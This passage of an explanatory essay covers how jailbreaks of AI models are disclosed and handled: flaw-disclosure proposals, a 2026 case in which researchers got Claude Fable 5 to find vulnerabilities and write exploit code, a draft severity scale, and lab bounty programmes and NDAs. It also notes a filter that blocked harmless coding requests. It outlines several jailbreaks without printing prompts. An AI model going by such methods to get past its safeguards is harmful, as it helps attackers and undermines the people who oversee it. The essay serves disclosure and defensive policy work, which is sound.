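Cattell and colleagues would avoid the question of whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability by using the broader term "flaw", which they define as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". They propose a system of coordinated flaw disclosure modelled on the one for software. Makers would write down what each model is for and what it should not do. An automated process would help reproduce reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The scope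 could also grow to include common uses the maker had not foreseen.

A single bad answer usually isn't worth reporting. Everybody expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use. An easy, repeatable way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting, because the operator may have to change more than the filter's training data to fix it. By the same test, the Echo Chamber and Time Bandit jailbreaks would qualify, but a single screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving would not.

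The word "unexpected" is a weak spot in the proposal. AI companies expect some jailbreaks to work, so a company could dismiss one as a known limitation. It could also write its statement of intent so narrowly that few reports would qualify. The independent panel is meant to handle such disputes, so it is the most important part of the proposal and the part companies have most reason to resist.

Piao and colleagues consider whether AI flaws need separate disclosure policies. One view is that ordinary policies already cover them, since a maker should fix a leak of customer data whatever caused it. On this view, AI differs in that people expect companies to prevent harmful content, whereas nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter.

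The other view is that a jailbreak needs different staff and different remedies, because engineers can't patch a model the way they patch code. The researchers don't decide between the two views, but they recommend that makers at least track safety problems. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, yet only 5% of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about these problems.

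The comparison with a spell-checker works for rude letters, because the spell-checker adds almost nothing to what the writer could do alone. It becomes less convincing as models become more capable, since a model that finds serious software flaws may add a great deal. When the US government restricted a model in June 2026, the central dispute was how much a particular jailbreak had added.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

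Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and produce code showing how to exploit one of them. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the matter quickly involved Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and White House officials.

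On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials told the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Kahn's *Fix this code* (2026) reported that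 Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

The government's side is less well documented. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a personal blog post by Qiaeru, cites a Tom's Hardware headline in which the Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls. Anthropic's post says the company "moved quickly", but does not address that accusation or say when Amazon first told the company about the finding. Without that date, it is hard to judge whether Anthropic had a fair amount of time to act, such as the 45 days CERT/CC normally allows.

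Anthropic then tested its claim about other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as a precaution.

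These results are strong evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and a flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows which one to look for. The tests also can't show how much further the same jailbreak might have gone. Officials had just learned that somebody had got past Anthropic's strongest safeguards within days, so they had some reason to want to know this before leaving the model online.

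Anthropic trained a new classifier, a kind of content filter, to block the method. It reported that the classifier stopped the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, from The Decoder, reports that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about those models, the fix can't have made the public much safer.

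It did help to end the dispute. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. CyberScoop reported that the company had reached an agreement with the Commerce Department that included the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

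### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic complained afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In July it published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A few companies already had criteria for AI flaws in general. Microsoft, for example, publishes a table of severity ratings for common types of flaws, as Piao and colleagues noted. CJS covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks.

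The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the rating on four scores, which it calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts |
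| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill a working attack takes | Users need skill and many retries | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the method | A trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

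The scorer first rates the jailbreak's capability gain. If that is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Anthropic may raise that level, for instance when no fix is likely soon or when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, but nobody may lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. The capability gain would be high because the model would give attackers something new and very valuable. If the jailbreak worked only for that flaw, it would score zero for breadth. The scorer could still raise the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed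 reasons for doing so.

If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the attacker now has other ways to find the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure added danger, and it answers the objection that many jailbreaks reveal only public information. It also favours Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, even though it led to two models being taken offline.

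The first axis also conflicts with CERT/CC's reasoning about systemic jailbreaks. CERT/CC considered Inception more worrying because it worked on so many services. But if a scorer counts jailbroken rivals among an attacker's existing tools, the jailbreak looks less serious on each service, because the attacker could use another one. Every company could then score the jailbreak at zero even though it still worked on all of their services. CJS has no axis for the number of products affected, so it can't replace an advisory that warns all the makers at once.

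Security companies also affect the discoverability score. A finder who publishes working prompts, as HiddenLayer did, raises it to the maximum, while a trusted finder who keeps them private leaves it at zero. This is realistic because publication helps attackers, but it also means publicity can make a jailbreak look more severe when the underlying weakness is the same.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help with most of the jailbreaks that security companies have publicized, at least when the output is a bomb recipe or hate speech. It is also an early draft on which Anthropic has asked for criticism. The company has a stake in the ratings, since a high one could lead a government to restrict its model again. The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but most of the judgement goes into the first score, and a zero there ends the process. Cattell and colleagues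 wanted an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and makers, but Anthropic's draft does not include one.

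## How do AI labs receive jailbreak reports and act on them?

In September 2024 an artist and hacker known as Amadon got ChatGPT to give instructions for a homemade bomb by presenting the request as part of a game. An explosives expert consulted by TechCrunch confirmed that the instructions could produce a working bomb. Amadon reported the finding to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which Bugcrowd operates, according to *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb* (Paganini, 2024). He was told that this was a model safety problem outside the programme's criteria, and Bugcrowd suggested a different channel.

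The answer makes sense for a programme that pays for flaws in websites and apps. But somebody trying to report a dangerous jailbreak had to start again elsewhere, and Kuszmar had even more trouble finding a contact two months later. Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 36% of the AI vendors they studied. Only 8% of the companies that make models lacked one, so the usual difficulty with the big labs is that their channels don't accept jailbreaks.

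### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has since added a Safety Bug Bounty for AI problems that are not conventional security flaws. Its rules, published on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), cover, for example, text that hijacks another person's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreak reports like Amadon's are again out of scope. OpenAI won't pay, for example, for getting a model to use rude language or to repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear, specific fix. Many jailbreaks have no such fix, so OpenAI is least likely to pay for reports of the ones that are hardest to repair.

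OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks through a private programme. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Researchers apply to take part, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

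*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that exceptional critical findings could now earn $172,000, over three times the July reward for a universal biological jailbreak. OpenAI mentioned the changes in a post about strengthening its own systems, so the extra money is probably meant mainly for conventional security flaws.

Anthropic started with an invitation-only bounty in August 2024, with a top reward of $15,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The article also includes the remark that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent". Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a contest with the same top reward, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted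 as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten.

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another bug bounty round to test its newer safeguards against weapons-related requests, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the maximum reward as $25,000.

This bounty also has an NDA. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave quote a rule against disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. Both work in AI safety research, Barton-Cooper at the non-profit MATS and Gleave as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for labs including OpenAI.

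Anthropic also runs a public bounty for security flaws on HackerOne, a platform similar to Bugcrowd. In May 2026, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from that bounty but gave an email address for reporting them. For security flaws, it promised to acknowledge reports within three business days and to take no legal action over good-faith research. It is unclear whether those promises also cover jailbreaks reported by email.

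In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Finders may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

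| Programme | Who may report | Top reward | What finders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $25,000 in 2025 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Their findings, once the timing is agreed |

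### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounties since at least 2023. Google (2023) ruled out harmful content that people generate in their own sessions and anything harmful that other tools could already do. Anthropic later used much the same idea in its severity scale.

In October 2025 Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws, which pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some defences can block a whole class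 of jailbreaks given a few examples.

Feedback tools work well for collecting single bad answers, which engineers can study in bulk, but they are a poor way to report a universal jailbreak because the lab most needs to know the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a legal form that promises no action. Neither let them describe a method, and the button didn't confirm that anyone had received the report.

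Meta accepts reports about its language models if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. Its bounty page doesn't mention jailbreaks by name, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave count Meta among the labs that exclude them. Piao and colleagues quote Meta as rejecting some AI flaws because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is a fair objection to a single screenshot, but a lab can set a standard for flaws that only work some of the time, as OpenAI did with its 50% threshold for hijacked agents.

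xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, offered $250 to $20,000 for security flaws and gave a separate email address for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated.

This is a single case, known only from the sender's account, and someone at the company may have read the report and acted on it. But someone who reports a jailbreak and gets no reply can't tell whether it still works, and so can't judge whether it is safe to publish or whether anyone else needs to be warned.

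### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the NDAs. In coordinated disclosure of software flaws, finders are usually asked to stay silent for only a few months, and they can privately tell other affected companies during that time. The labs' NDAs have no end date, and it is unclear whether someone who signs one may warn a second lab whose model has the same weakness.

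Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak safely is too strong, at least for Anthropic, which gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks of any kind. Their complaint about what happens after a report is better founded. They write that they have had to approach personal contacts at labs to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do.

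They also suggest that labs may ignore reports for legal reasons, since a record that a lab knew about a danger could help someone sue it. This is possible, but they don't show that it explains any particular failure to reply, and outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a safety team being overworked.

The labs have good reasons for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that if somebody posts a working universal jailbreak on social media, anyone can use it until the lab blocks it. A fix may also take a long time or fail to hold. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and have no near-term remedy, and Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that some AI flaws "cannot be fixed directly". A fixed disclosure deadline could therefore lead a finder to publish a method that still works.

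This is a good reason to withhold the prompts and the dangerous answers, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that the lab has already fixed, or about the fact that somebody found one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose that NDAs should still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but that finders should be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected labs.

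Anthropic already runs its cyber channel without an NDA, so at least one lab thinks this much openness is manageable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between that channel and the weapons bounty to government pressure after the Fable 5 case, and the timing fits. The difference may also exist because a company can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model finds in its software, whereas instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous once they are out.

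Their other main complaint is that labs grade the reports themselves, often by standards that outsiders can't see. A lab that accepts a universal jailbreak may have to pay for it and admit that its safeguards failed, so it has a motive to grade strictly. Anthropic's ten questions and OpenAI's five leave less room for argument, because a jailbreak has to get answers to all of them. But entrants still don't know how detailed an answer must be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to publish their grading standards and let an independent expert hear appeals.

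They report that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many labs, gets uneven results. Labs listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for improving safeguards.

Labs also learn about jailbreaks from sources other than reports. Anthropic, for example, pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that people who find a jailbreak might sell it if they have no well-paid legitimate channel for reporting it. The NDAs may drive away some people who would never sell one. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical of the terms, and one with relevant interests thought that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

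### What "mitigated" means

Even when a lab responds, it can be hard to find out what changed. BleepingComputer could still use the Time Bandit jailbreak when CERT/CC described it as mitigated. According to Digitpatrox's repost of BleepingComputer's article, the jailbreak worked "with only some mitigations in place", such as deleting the offending prompts, though there may have been other mitigations its journalists did not know about.

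CERT/CC had already seen ChatGPT delete prompts in its own tests, so the one mitigation that BleepingComputer could identify may have existed before OpenAI acted on the report. There is some evidence of a further change, because heise online, citing BleepingComputer, wrote that the jailbreak now needed a few small extra tricks. In security, a flaw can be mitigated without being removed, as long as the risk is reduced, so CERT/CC's statement may be literally true, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the jailbreak no longer worked.

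CERT/CC's note on Inception and the unnamed jailbreak is harder to interpret. CERT/CC credited various makers with statements and changes to their services, but in the note's entries for individual makers, it reported receiving no statement from six of the seven. The seventh, DeepSeek, promised to keep improving its model's security but mentioned no specific change.

The missing statements don't prove that the six did nothing. OpenAI's entry in the Time Bandit note also records that CERT/CC received no statement, although the note includes a quote from an OpenAI spokesperson. The entries probably include only statements that makers submitted formally.

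Outsiders can check whether a lab has fixed a jailbreak by trying it again, but a failed attempt is weak evidence of a fix. In late 2024, Marco Figueroa of Mozilla published ways to get ChatGPT to write attack code. SecurityWeek's journalists could not reproduce them and, in *ChatGPT Jailbreak*, took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched the flaws. OpenAI may well have done so, but it may also have blocked only the published wording, or the journalists may have been unlucky.

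Anthropic was more informative about Fable 5, because it published how often its new filter stopped the method. Any lab could similarly run a reported jailbreak many times before and after a fix, with some variations in wording, and publish both success rates without revealing the prompts.

### Reporting through a third party

One option for a finder who can't get an answer from a lab, or doesn't want to sign its NDA, is 0DIN, a bug bounty that Mozilla launched in June 2024 to pay for flaws in other companies' AI. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed 41 models and products from 14 developers, including Google, Meta and X. It is hard to get paid anywhere else for jailbreaking those three companies' models. 0DIN offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It rejects reports on some common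 subjects, such as illegal drugs in the case of Claude and Grok.

These rewards are small for a serious finding. OpenAI could pay at least 50 times as much for a universal biological jailbreak, if it accepted the finder into its programme.

FLARE-AI, which researchers at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released in July 2026, helps finders get a report to the right place. Anyone can fill in its online form, which produces a standardized report that software can read. The finder can then have the system send the report to AI developers, government agencies, incident databases or CERT/CC's VINCE platform (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). CERT/CC reviews what it receives and, if it sees good reason, contacts all the affected makers. With a form like this, Kuszmar might have reached CERT/CC weeks earlier.

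Lauren McIlvenny advised FLARE-AI and works at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. She says CERT/CC staff can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for flaws reported through FLARE-AI. Most jailbreaks are more likely to get a note than a CVE identifier because of the CVE rules on imperfect detection. FLARE-AI can't force a lab to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but call it an early-stage project that depends on labs choosing to take part.

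They would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who the finders are, accept their reports year-round and grade every report by the same published standard. It would then alert all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo that gives the labs reasonable time to fix the problem. Afterwards, it would help finders publish with credit and pay them from a fund the labs contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took, figures that no lab's NDA-bound bounty program now provides.

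A clearinghouse would let a finder report a jailbreak to every lab at once, and no lab would grade its own failures. But its collection of working jailbreaks would be very valuable to a thief, and labs that fund its rewards could threaten to leave if they disliked the grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about such flaws. Labs might prefer that arrangement, which requires less of them and gives outside researchers no role.

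Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify how long the embargo should last, which matters most when nobody can find a lasting fix. For a dangerous jailbreak, the clearinghouse could keep to a fixed deadline like CERT/CC's but announce only that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how severe it is. It could withhold the method for as long as the jailbreak works. Customers and governments could then take precautions, and attackers would learn little they could use.
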